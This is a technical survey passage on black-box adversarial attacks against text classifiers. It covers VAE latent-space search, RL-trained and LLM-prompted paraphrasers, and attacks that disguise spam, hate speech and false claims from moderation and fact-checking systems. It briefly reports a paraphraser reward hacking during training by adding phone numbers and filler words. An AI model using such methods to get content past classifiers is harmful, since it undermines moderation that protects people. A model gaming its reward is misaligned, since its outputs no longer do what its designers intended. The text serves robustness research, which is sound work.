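An ordinary autoencoder assigns each sentence a single point in the latent space. A VAE assigns it a region. For a sentence $x$, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid x)$. Training draws a random point $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder has to reproduce $x$ from it. The objective, which training maximises, is

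$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the sentence's distribution is from the prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian shared by all sentences. For one coordinate with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the penalty is

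$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right).$$

The penalty is zero if $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, and 3.8 if the encoder moves the sentence to $m = 2$ and narrows its spread to $s = 0.1$. The ELBO is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed the log-probability that the whole model gives the sentence, which is too hard to calculate directly.

The two terms conflict. Reproducing sentences would be easiest if each region shrank to a point far from the others, but then the gaps between them could decode to anything. The KL penalty keeps the regions wide and close together, so some of them overlap. The decoder has to reconstruct several sentences from any point in an overlap, and it does this better if those sentences are alike. Training therefore encourages a VAE to place similar sentences near one another. Shen and colleagues had shown that the training objective of the adversarial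 autoencoder, the model used in the GAN attack, does not encourage this.

If the penalty dominates, the encoder gives every sentence the same standard Gaussian. The vector then holds no information about the sentence, and the decoder ignores it and works as an ordinary language model. This problem, called KL vanishing, would make the latent space useless to an attacker, since moving through it would have no consistent effect on the output.

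### OPTIMUS, the VAE behind the attack

Moraffah and Liu use OPTIMUS, a VAE that Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) built from two existing language models. The encoder is BERT (110 million parameters) and the decoder is GPT-2 (117 million). BERT places a special marker before every sentence, and OPTIMUS multiplies BERT's final vector for that marker by a matrix to get the latent vector. OPTIMUS gives the latent vector to GPT-2 in two ways. It stores the vector as an extra memory item that every layer can attend to, and it also adds the vector to each token's vector. The memory method worked much better than the addition, and using both worked slightly better still.

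Li, Gao and colleagues train the autoencoder in ten cycles to prevent KL vanishing. The first half of each cycle has no KL penalty, so the encoder learns to put useful information in the vector. The weight of the penalty then rises from 0 to 1 over a quarter of the cycle and stays at 1 for the last quarter. They also stop reducing the penalty for any coordinate once that penalty is below a chosen threshold.

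They show how smooth the latent space is by moving in ten equal steps from "children are looking for the water to be clear" to "there are two people playing soccer". After two steps, the decoder writes "children are looking at the water", and after three, "the children are looking at a large group of people". Halfway along, the sentence describes people watching ducks. Each sentence is fluent and resembles its neighbors, but a single step can replace the water with a crowd, so a smooth space makes large jumps in meaning less likely but doesn't rule them out.

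Moraffah and Liu fine-tune OPTIMUS for one pass through the training set of each dataset they attack, so its output resembles the reviews or news items the victim classifier normally receives.

### One round of the attack

The attacker encodes the original text once, as $z$, and chooses a starting value for $\mu$, the mean of the displacements. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw 20 displacements $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{20}$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate.
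2. Decode each point $z + \delta_i$ into a text $x_i^*$.
3. Submit the 20 texts to the victim classifier and calculate a loss for each from the probabilities it returns.
4. Use the losses to move $\mu$ towards displacements that did well.

The loss for a candidate $x^*$ is

$$L(x^*) = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}\right) + \lambda\,\big(1 - R(x, x^*)\big).$$

The first part is the loss from the coffee-review example, known as the Carlini–Wagner loss, which researchers first used for attacks on images. In the second part, $R$ is the recall version of BERTScore, with extra weight on rare words, and $\lambda$ sets how much a drop in similarity counts.

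The choice of $\lambda$ can change which candidate the search favours. Suppose the first candidate leaves the classifier at 0.55 for the correct label and 0.45 for the wrong one, with $R = 0.9$, and the second flips the label, with $R = 0.7$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their losses are 0.25 and 0.15, so the search favours the second. With $\lambda = 2$, the losses are 0.40 and 0.60, so it favours the first, which is more similar to the original but does not flip the label. Moraffah and Liu tried values from 0.25 to 2 and found that 0.5 and 1 worked best.

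The loss uses recall rather than precision, so it barely penalises anything the rewrite adds. For example, a rewrite could repeat a favourable review, add a complaint and still have high recall.

### Estimating a gradient from losses alone

The attacker cannot differentiate the victim classifier, and the decoder's choice of words has no gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) avoid both problems by treating everything between the displacement and the loss as a black box. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, present them as a general method for optimising a function that can only be evaluated.

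Write $L(\delta)$ for the loss of the text decoded from $z + \delta$, and $\pi(\delta \mid \mu)$ for the Gaussian density of the displacements. The attacker wants a small average loss,

$$J(\mu) = \int L(\delta)\,\pi(\delta \mid \mu)\,d\delta.$$

Only the density depends on $\mu$, so the gradient does not involve the derivative of $L$:

$$\nabla_\mu J = \int L(\delta)\,\nabla_\mu \pi(\delta \mid \mu)\,d\delta.$$

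The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\mu \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\mu \log \pi$. Substituting this turns the integral back into an average over displacements, which the attacker can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla_\mu J = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta)\,\nabla_\mu \log \pi(\delta \mid \mu)\big].$$

For a Gaussian, $\nabla_\mu \log \pi(\delta \mid \mu) = (\delta - \mu)/\sigma^2$. With $p$ samples, the estimate is therefore

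$$g = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} L(\delta_i)\,\frac{\delta_i - \mu}{\sigma^2},$$

and the update is $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. *Improving Evolutionary Strategies with Generative Neural Networks* (2019) gives two other names for this estimate, the score-function estimator and REINFORCE.

Take a latent space with one coordinate, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. Two samples land at $+1$ and $-1$, and their texts have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. The estimate is

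$$g = \frac{0.2 \times 1 + 1.0 \times (-1)}{2} = -0.4.$$

With a step size of 0.5, $\mu$ moves from 0 to 0.2, towards the sample with the lower loss. The next samples will centre on 0.2. This update works even if neither text flips the label, because the probabilities show which direction lowers the loss.

The "natural" in the name refers to a correction that Wierstra and colleagues apply to the gradient. Without it, the updates grow as the distribution narrows, and the search overshoots as it nears a solution. Moraffah and Liu give the uncorrected formula, but this makes no difference in their case because the correction multiplies the gradient for the mean by $\sigma^2$, which they fix at 1.

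### The same method on images

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already used this method against image classifiers. It also tunes the mean of a Gaussian by NES, chooses the Gaussian's spread separately and uses the Carlini–Wagner loss. Earlier attackers had used NES to estimate the gradient of the loss at a single image, which is unreliable if the classifier's output changes abruptly. Averaging the loss over a distribution smooths out these changes. The same argument applies to text, where the decoder's output jumps from one sentence to another.

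Before each update, NATTACK subtracts the batch's average loss from each sample's loss and divides by the standard deviation, a step that the published S2B2-Attack algorithm lacks. Suppose that $\mu = 0$ and both samples land on the same side, at 1.0 and 0.5, with losses of 1.0 and 1.2. The plain estimate is $+0.8$, so $\mu$ moves away from both samples, even though the farther one had the lower loss. Subtracting the average loss of 1.1 changes the estimate to $-0.025$, and $\mu$ moves slightly towards the sample with the lower loss. These sampling errors average out over many samples, but 20 samples are few for a space with dozens or hundreds of coordinates.

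A related technique, the cross-entropy method, draws samples from a distribution and refits the distribution to the best samples. *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation* (Ni, Gong and Liu, 2025) applies this method to black-box attacks on text.

### What the attack learns

S2B2-Attack keeps the encoder and decoder fixed and learns only the mean $\mu$, from scratch for each original text. The model of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, can produce any number of texts once trained.

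The word "variational" refers to how OPTIMUS learned its latent space. Variational inference approximates a distribution that is too hard to calculate, and the VAE's encoder does this for the distribution of a sentence's latent vectors. The attack itself moves the centre of a Gaussian to reduce an average loss that does not include the KL penalty, so it does no variational inference.

Moraffah and Liu run 50 rounds of 20 samples, so learning takes at most 1,000 queries per text. They consider this comparable to TextFooler, which needs about 1,130 queries on IMDB in one of the results they cite. The attacker then draws texts from the learned distribution. Some may still fail to change the classifier's label, so checking them takes more queries unless the attacker reuses a text that already changed it during the search.

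The mean cannot move far with these settings, which are fifty steps and a step size of 0.01. Along any direction, the expected gradient is the covariance between the loss and a random number with a standard deviation of 1, so it cannot exceed the standard deviation of the losses. If that were 2, the fifty steps could move $\mu$ by at most $50 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 1$, or one standard deviation of the noise, apart from random error. By the same calculation, NATTACK, with 600 steps and much narrower noise, could move its mean by up to 480 standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation can still make misclassified texts noticeably more common, but much of the attack's success may come from trying many texts near the original, and less from the learned mean.

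The noise is large. It has a variance of 1, the same as the standard Gaussian that the VAE's training encourages the vectors of all sentences together to follow. If they do, each displacement is about as long as the distance from the centre of the space to a typical sentence, which is 5.7 in 32 dimensions and 28 in 768. Zhao, Dua and Singh found adversaries in their GAN's 100-dimensional space at average distances of 0.12 to 0.26. Moraffah and Liu describe their displacements as slight, which would be true only if the fine-tuned encoder spreads its vectors much more widely than the prior.

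### Limits that Moraffah and Liu concede

The attack is black-box with respect to the classifier's weights, but the attacker needs the classifier's training set to fine-tune OPTIMUS. This data is easy to get for a public benchmark, but the operator of a commercial classifier would rarely publish it. An attacker could try similar texts from elsewhere, but OPTIMUS might then reproduce the original texts less accurately.

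Moraffah and Liu also state that the attack does not work on generative models used as classifiers, such as GPT and T5, but they give no reason. The loss requires only a probability for each class, which can be obtained from some generative models by using the probabilities of the words that name the classes. Whether the attack works may therefore depend on the model and the attacker's access to it.

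The researchers designed the attack only to flip the label and did not test whether it could make the classifier confident in the wrong answer. The attack also takes a lot of computation to use in adversarial training, in which developers generate new adversarial examples while the classifier learns, because each example requires its own search.

### Long reviews in a short vector

Li, Gao and colleagues pre-trained OPTIMUS on 1.99 million sentences from English Wikipedia, with a maximum length of 64, presumably in tokens. They acknowledge that a compact vector limits how much information the model can encode, and that the model has difficulty with long or complex sentences. By comparison, the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked averaged 215 words.

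Fine-tuning on longer texts doesn't remove this limit. Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned OPTIMUS on short SNLI sentences and on Yelp reviews that, judging by their figures, were roughly 100 words long. They varied how much information the vector could hold and measured the reconstruction loss, which is the negative log-probability of the original text given its vector. When the KL term rose from about 4 to 29, the loss for SNLI sentences fell by 37%, from 29.2 to 18.4. For Yelp reviews, a similar increase reduced the loss by less than 3%, from 334.3 to 325.8, so the vector added very little information about a review.

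A decoder with so little information would tend to write a plausible review of the same general kind. When Li, Gao and colleagues interpolated between two positive reviews, the generated text relied on stock phrases such as "i will definitely be back".

These measurements come from a version with 32 coordinates. Microsoft Research (2020), which published the code, recommends 768 for manipulating sentences, and a larger vector can hold more information. Moraffah and Liu do not say which size they used, or whether they shortened long reviews or split them into parts, although they describe Yelp and IMDB as document-level datasets.

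Moraffah and Liu's eight published examples come from Yelp and AG News, and every original is under 50 words long. The rewrites stay very close to the originals and preserve even rare names such as "Henry Astorga" and "Tetsuo Ishihara". But Moraffah and Liu publish no rewritten IMDB review and do not measure how accurately their fine-tuned model reproduces a text when no noise is added. Encoding alone might therefore lose details of a long review.

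## Paraphrase models steered by the classifier's answers

The paraphrasing models in SCPN and MAYA generate sentences without using the classifier's answers, although MAYA then uses those answers to choose among the results. Several research groups have used the answers to guide the generation itself.

An attacker can use the classifier's answers to steer a paraphrase model by training or prompting it. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce misclassified sentences for any input. In prompting, a large language model with fixed weights rewrites the text, receives the classifier's answer in its next prompt, and revises the rewrite.

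### A reward for misclassified paraphrases

Kassem and Saad call their method targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning (TPRL). Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities, but not its gradients, to calculate the reward.

The paraphraser is FLAN-T5, a version of T5. Kassem and Saad first trained it on 96,073 paraphrase pairs, filtered from 560,550 in seven collections. They removed pairs that shared more than half their words, had the shared words in much the same order, or differed too much in meaning. Training on the remaining pairs should teach the model to reword and reorder sentences rather than copy them.

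Reinforcement learning comes next. For an original $x$ with true label $y$, the paraphraser writes $x'$ and receives the reward

$$r(x, x') = 0.5\,\big(1 - p_F(y \mid x')\big) + 0.5\,\text{MI}(x, x').$$

Here $p_F(y \mid x')$ is the probability that the victim classifier gives to the true label. MI (mutual implication) is the average of a separate model's estimated probabilities that the original implies the rewrite and that the rewrite implies the original.

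Suppose the classifier gives the original a 0.95 probability of being positive. An exact copy gets a reward of about 0.53, nearly all of it for preserving meaning. An unrelated sentence that the classifier is certain is negative gets 0.50, all of it for confusing the classifier. A rewrite that does well on both, with a probability of 0.30 and an MI of 0.90, gets 0.80. A rewrite with a probability of 0.05 and an MI of only 0.70 gets slightly more, 0.825, because the reward is a sum and more confusion can make up for some lost meaning. Kassem and Saad acknowledge that a single number is a limited way to pursue two goals.

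A model trained on this reward alone might discover some odd phrase that always fools the classifier. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original paraphraser. In simplified form, it is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, x')\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the paraphraser during training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The KL penalty grows when the trained model favours words that the original paraphraser considered improbable.

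The gradient of the average reward has the same form as the NES estimate, with the paraphraser's weights in place of the Gaussian's mean. TPRL uses a variant of proximal policy optimisation, which also limits how much each update can change the paraphraser.

Kassem and Saad tested five classifiers from the BERT family. The classifiers' accuracy averaged between 35% and 42% on sentences rewritten by TPRL, and between 63% and 90% on sentences from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. The gap is large, although the averages may not cover the same datasets, because without reinforcement learning the paraphraser's output failed the MI filter on some of them.

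Three annotators checked 36 of TPRL's adversarial rewrites of film reviews and found 72% valid. A style-transfer attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy further than TPRL did, to between 28% and 37%, but only 32% of its rewrites passed the same check. A valid rewrite can still change the reviewer's meaning. One reviewer praised *The Bourne Identity* as proof that "a fresh take is always possible". In TPRL's rewrite, the film proves that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which is still praise but for nearly the opposite reason.

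Training a rewriter this way predates large pre-trained models. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a smaller network on 5 million paraphrases and misspellings, then rewarded it for lowering the probability of the true label, preserving the meaning and making few edits. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 38% to 79% on IMDB and from 34% to 72% on AG News. In a check of 100 successful examples, 94.6% of the annotators' labels matched the original label. The network can also misspell words, so these results do not come from paraphrasing alone.

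### Constraints inside the reward

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, use a product where TPRL uses a sum:

$$r(x, x') = \max\Big(0,\ \min\big(\alpha,\ \eta\,\delta(x, x')\,[\,p_F(y \mid x) - p_F(y \mid x')\,]\big)\Big)$$

The bracket contains the drop in the probability of the true label; $\eta$ scales this drop and $\alpha$ caps it. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so a rewrite that breaks any constraint gets no reward, however much it lowers that probability.

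A rewrite must meet five constraints. A language-inference model must give a probability below 0.2 that the rewrite contradicts the original, the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors must be at least 0.8, and another model must classify the rewrite as acceptable English. The rewrite must also be within 30 characters of the original's length, and it must not start or end with a phrase such as "however" unless the original does.

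Training also subtracts a baseline from each reward, much as NATTACK subtracts the average loss of a batch. The baseline is the average reward of 48 candidates for the same original sentence. As in TPRL, a penalty keeps the model close to the paraphraser it started from, here a version of T5.

To attack a text, the trained model generates 48 candidates, and the attack succeeds if at least one meets the constraints and changes the classifier's label. The table gives success rates on short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and financial news (Financial PhraseBank) for four ways of generating the candidates. The figures after training are for the better of two training settings.

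| How the model generates candidates | Reviews, before training | Reviews, after | Financial news, before | Financial news, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Beam search, some forced variety | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Beam search, much forced variety | 24.5% | 66.0% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Before training, ordinary beam search is the worst method on both datasets, because it produces 48 very similar sentences and an untrained paraphraser needs variety to fool the classifier by chance. After training, it is the best method, presumably because the model's most probable sentences are now the ones that fool the classifier.

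Roth and colleagues trained each model three times and reported the run that did best on validation data. The runs varied a great deal, so a single attempt could do much worse. In a separate test on classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, they averaged three runs, and success against a BERT classifier still rose from 42.2% to 95.8%. In one example, "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?", which the classifier labeled as a question about an abbreviation. That label is wrong for both questions, although they don't mean quite the same thing.

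Under the same constraints, the trained paraphraser succeeded on 85.5% of the film reviews with an average of 48 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% with an average of 52. The strongest word-level attack succeeded on 93.9% but used 976 queries.

People rejected some of the examples that had passed the automatic constraints. In a small human check on the financial news, 59% of the trained model's adversarial examples kept their true label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-level attack and all of the untrained paraphraser's examples. Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives about 52% for the trained model and 11% for the untrained one. This rough correction reduces the trained model's advantage from about eight times to between four and five times.

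### What the model learns to exploit

Roth and colleagues needed several attempts to get the constraints right. They list outputs the model produced during training from a review which says that the film *Safe Conduct* "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The model deleted "fails to", wrote "fails to fail to hit", stopped halfway through the sentence, added phone numbers, repeated the word "and" to fill the available length, and added "but why?" at the end. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means producing outputs that score well without doing what the reward's designers wanted. After seeing these outputs, Roth and colleagues added the rules on length and contrast phrases, but relied on the existing constraints to prevent most of the other behaviours.

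A reward that is zero outside the constraints gives a very close paraphrase no more reward than one that barely meets them, so training doesn't push the model to stay far from the limit. TPRL's summed reward does increase with similarity, but it never rules out a rewrite entirely.

Training also reduces variety. The model found an average of 27.6 successful rewrites per financial news item, but many may be near-duplicates. In one published set, the original says that net sales "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million, and all six successful rewrites say that sales "were limited to" that amount. The rewrites differ only in a capital letter, an added "the" or where the earlier figure of EUR 59.9 million is cut off, so they are not six separate weaknesses. Roth and colleagues also found that, with random sampling, the output contained fewer distinct word pairs as training continued. In one of TPRL's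 runs, against BERT on hate speech, the generator collapsed and learned no useful attack.

An attacker can also train a paraphraser on ranked examples of its own output instead of using rewards. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes attacks meant to make one language model fail a benchmark question while others still answer it as before. The paraphraser writes several versions of each question, and the attacker ranks them by how well they do this. The attacker then trains the paraphraser on the best versions, or on pairs of good and bad versions to teach it to prefer the good ones. The same procedure could work against a classifier, but the paper's attacks target only benchmark questions.

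### One training run for many texts

S2B2-Attack uses up to 1,000 queries on every text, while a trained paraphraser makes most of its queries during training. TPRL trains for thirty epochs. If each epoch covers the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 once, with one query per sentence, training takes about 208,000 queries, enough for S2B2-Attack to attack about 208 texts at 1,000 queries each. Training a paraphraser therefore takes fewer queries than separate searches when attacking thousands of reviews, but more when attacking a few dozen.

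Comparisons of query counts often leave out the queries made during training. The 48 queries that Roth and colleagues report cover only the attack itself. In each of many training epochs, their method queries the classifier once for each training text and then up to 48 more times to update that text's baseline. Once trained, however, the model writes a candidate in milliseconds.

Training a paraphrase model in advance is more worthwhile if the model also works on classifiers it has never queried. Kassem and Saad describe their policies as universal, but their evidence comes from retraining classifiers. After BERT-large had trained on sentences made to fool DeBERTa, its accuracy on SST-2 rose from 91.4% to 93.2%, more than the 92.6% it reached with sentences made to fool BERT-large itself. Sentences aimed at one classifier are therefore useful training data for another, but the experiment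 does not measure how often they fool the second classifier.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind MAYA) uses much lighter training, adjusting only 0.6 million of BERT's 109.5 million parameters. Its model replaces individual tokens instead of rewriting whole sentences. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions, and its reward is the drop in the true label's probability. To attack a text, it ranks the tokens by importance, as TextFooler does with words, and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three.

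| Dataset | Victim's accuracy, untrained attacker | Victim's accuracy, trained attacker | Queries, untrained | Queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7% | 2.0% | 18 | 13 |
| MNLI, same text types as in training | 3.0% | 0.9% | 14 | 15 |
| MNLI, new text types | 2.1% | 0.8% | 32 | 16 |

Most of the success comes from ordinary BERT substitutions, so training can add only a few points. The rewrites are a weaker result. Chen and colleagues designed a second reward for similarity to the original, but gave it no weight in the final version because no setting was consistently better. Their method also has no grammar constraint. In one example, the attacker replaced a full stop with "g", turning "people." into "peopleg", and BERT's answer changed from entailment to neutral. Any reader would ignore the typing error, so the example is valid, but a spelling checker could catch it.

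### Steering without any queries

In *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025), the attacker sends the victim classifier no queries before submitting the finished text. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the victim's task, such as spam detection, but not its training data or its answers. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task. The substitute is GPT-2 with one extra layer of about a thousand parameters, and only that layer needs training.

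The attack keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest. Before each new word, it calculates how a change in GPT-2's internal vectors would increase the substitute classifier's error, and moves the vectors in that direction ten times. It then chooses the word from a mixture of the ordinary and the steered probabilities:

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{ordinary}}(w)^{0.03}\; p_{\text{steered}}(w)^{0.97}$$

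Because the substitute is the attacker's own model, its gradients are available.

The attacker submits only one text. Against BERT classifiers, the attack succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets of sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. TextFooler's success rate was zero on all four, although Na and colleagues allowed it only ten queries, far fewer than it normally needs. Success rates against RoBERTa, DeBERTa and several other classifiers were usually about as high as against BERT, or higher.

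In the published procedure, GPT-2 never receives the second half of the original, so it cannot paraphrase that half, and any fact that appears only there is lost. Na and colleagues found that keeping less than half of the text raised the success rate but sharply lowered similarity. Strengthening the steering raised the success rate only slightly. Much of the attack's success may therefore come from replacing half the text, regardless of what replaces it.

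Their human evaluation was more favourable. Four people judged 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets and gave the rewrites about 3.8 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. They also identified the correct label almost as often for the rewrites as for the originals, 82% against 84% for sensitive information and 94% against 97% for spam. The unchanged first half of the text may often be enough to show the label.

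### Putting the classifier's answer in the prompt

A large language model can use feedback without any training. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this in *From Insight to Exploit*. In Dynamic Deceptor, one language model explains what in the text probably led to the classifier's answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original. If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the models receive the outcome and try again, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor leaves out the first two models and gives the rewriter the same general instructions each time, with a note on whether the last attempt fooled the classifier and was similar enough.

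Both versions are decision-based. The victims were large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, prompted to classify a text. In the results below, the same model served as attacker and victim.

| Text to disguise | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam from a second dataset | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
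| Hateful or offensive posts | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An older attack asks a language model to add typing errors, swap synonyms or paraphrase without analysing the text. Its success rate never exceeded 1.2% on the same tasks. Dynamic Deceptor also worked when GPT-4o attacked Llama-3-70B, with success rates between 48% and 93%. On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

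The success rates probably include many rewrites that are no longer harmful. All the attacks tried to change the classifier's label from harmful to harmless, so a rewrite that removes the harm also counts as a success if the similarity model does not detect the change. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found that hateful posts had become less aggressive, spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and some false statements had acquired fictional settings, which could change whether they were false. They did not measure how common these changes were.

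This also makes the results on other classifiers hard to interpret. Rewrites that fooled GPT-4o also fooled separate classifiers 68% to 100% of the time, with the 100% figure for hateful posts. Sultana and colleagues regard this as strong transferability, but very high transfer would also be expected if the rewrites had lost their original label, because every good classifier will call a post harmless if it is no longer hateful.

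### How much the feedback contributes

A language model given eight or ten attempts might succeed just because it gets that many tries. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* on fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim and decide whether it is true. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim. After each failure, another uses the system's true-or-false verdict and the results of the similarity checks to revise the first agent's instructions. The attack can query the system at most ten times per claim.

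The claims came from a sample of 500 political statements. A rewrite had to pass two vector-based similarity tests, a check by GPT-4o that the central assertion was unchanged, and a check that it read well. In the first column of results, the rewriter had ten attempts, but its instructions never changed.

| Fact-checking system | Fixed instructions | Instructions revised from the last attempt | Instructions revised from all attempts |
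|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| ICL, built on Qwen2-VL-72B | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| Verifact, built on GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster, an older system that matches words | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

On the three modern systems, feedback added 4 to 10 points over repeated rewriting without it. The 10-point gain on ICL is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point gain on Verifact could be. A single yes or no evidently gives the second agent some information, but most of the success comes from the rewriter's ability to produce varied sentences.

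In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave their attackers more feedback. The target was a ModernBERT classifier that distinguished accounts of real events from invented ones with 78% accuracy. Llama 3.3 and human volunteers each had up to ten attempts to rewrite an account so that its label changed. After every attempt, they received the class probabilities for that version and all the earlier ones.

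| Direction of the attack | Llama 3.3 | Human volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented account look true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a true account look invented | 4.2% | 52.2% |

The language model did far better than people at making invented accounts look true but almost always failed to make true accounts look invented, although it had the same kind of feedback in both tasks. An additional experiment suggests why. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for a plain paraphrase without mentioning deception, a single rewrite made 35.4% of invented accounts look true and 0.8% of true accounts look invented. With the adversarial instructions, the first attempt reached 53.8% and 0.0%. The model's normal writing already resembled text the classifier labelled true, and the instructions strengthened that tendency but could not reverse it.

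Further attempts raised the figure from 53.8% to 90.6%. The experiment had no group that made ten attempts without seeing the probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from feedback and how much from the extra attempts.

Another 349 people in this study rated how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the original account. They rated the language model's versions about as highly as the originals, but rated the volunteers' versions lower. The researchers excluded the 70 worst of the volunteers' versions. The summaries were only three sentences long, so raters would notice a changed story but not a changed detail. Rewriting cannot change the true label in this task, because an invented event stays invented however someone describes it. This removes a doubt that remains about the results on hate speech and spam.

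### Choosing between training and prompting

Bethany and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning because, they explain, a yes-or-no answer and ten queries would give a model too little reward to learn from. This is a good argument against training a separate model for each claim, but TPRL avoids the problem by learning from thousands of texts and receiving a probability for each. The choice between training and prompting therefore depends largely on the attacker's access. An attacker with many queries and visible probabilities can train a model, while one with few queries and only labels has to prompt.

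Prompting costs more for each text. Bethany and colleagues spent 30 to 50 cents and 45 to 90 seconds per claim. But the attacker needs no training data and can switch to a better language model as soon as one appears. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models might raise these success rates. They might also detect changes in meaning more reliably, which would lower the rates.

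Prompted models can also fall into a narrow style. The successful rewrites of political claims were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often. A false claim that someone did something can become true if "reportedly" is added, and the fact-checker would then be right to change its verdict. The similarity thresholds came from human ratings of 200 other pairs, but nobody rated the successful rewrites. A recognisable style also makes the attack easier to defend against. When Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify every rewritten claim before the fact-checker received it, success against the three modern systems fell by 48% to 65%.

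Prompting gives the attacker more direct control over meaning in one respect. The attacker can replace the similarity check at any time, and can have the next rewrite correct a specific problem. A trained paraphraser learns its constraints during training, so an attacker who finds them too loose can filter the output but must retrain the model to change what it writes.

However, repeated rounds can exploit a weak check, much as training exploits a weak reward. On spam, Static Deceptor with Llama-3-70B had a higher success rate than the more elaborate Dynamic Deceptor. When Sultana and colleagues read Static Deceptor's outputs, they found that many contained only fragments of the original message, yet Llama's own similarity check had scored them highly.

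## Success rates and similarity scores of the three search spaces, side by side

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because researchers attack different classifiers and have different standards for accepting a rewrite. Moraffah and Liu ran six sentence-level attacks, covering all three search spaces, on the same classifiers and datasets. S2B2-Attack draws candidates from a learned distribution, and the attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh draws them from a GAN's latent space. The other four use paraphrases. SCPN and SynPG rewrite a text to fit a template. MAYA-decision and MAYA-score are versions of MAYA limited to sentence-level changes. MAYA-decision uses only the predicted labels, while MAYA-score uses class probabilities to pick the paraphrase that makes the correct class least probable.

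The attacks targeted classifiers built on three pre-trained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The table gives success rates against BERT, with the USE similarity between the original and the rewrite in brackets.

| Attack | Feedback | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | probabilities | 81.2% (0.72) | 62.2% (0.65) | 66.9% (0.71) |
| MAYA-score | probabilities | 75.2% (0.56) | 54.7% (0.46) | 52.8% (0.48) |
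| MAYA-decision | labels | 71.3% (0.54) | 49.8% (0.46) | 48.9% (0.48) |
| GAN | labels | 70.2% (0.62) | 44.6% (0.51) | 38.6% (0.48) |
| SynPG | none | 66.8% (0.51) | 35.1% (0.39) | 45.1% (0.39) |
| SCPN | none | 63.4% (0.58) | 38.2% (0.44) | 48.2% (0.45) |

S2B2-Attack had the highest success rate and the highest similarity for all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. MAYA-score always had the second-highest success rate, 5.6 to 14.1 points behind. The choice of classifier made little difference, since each attack's success rate on a given dataset varied by at most 5 points across the three classifiers.

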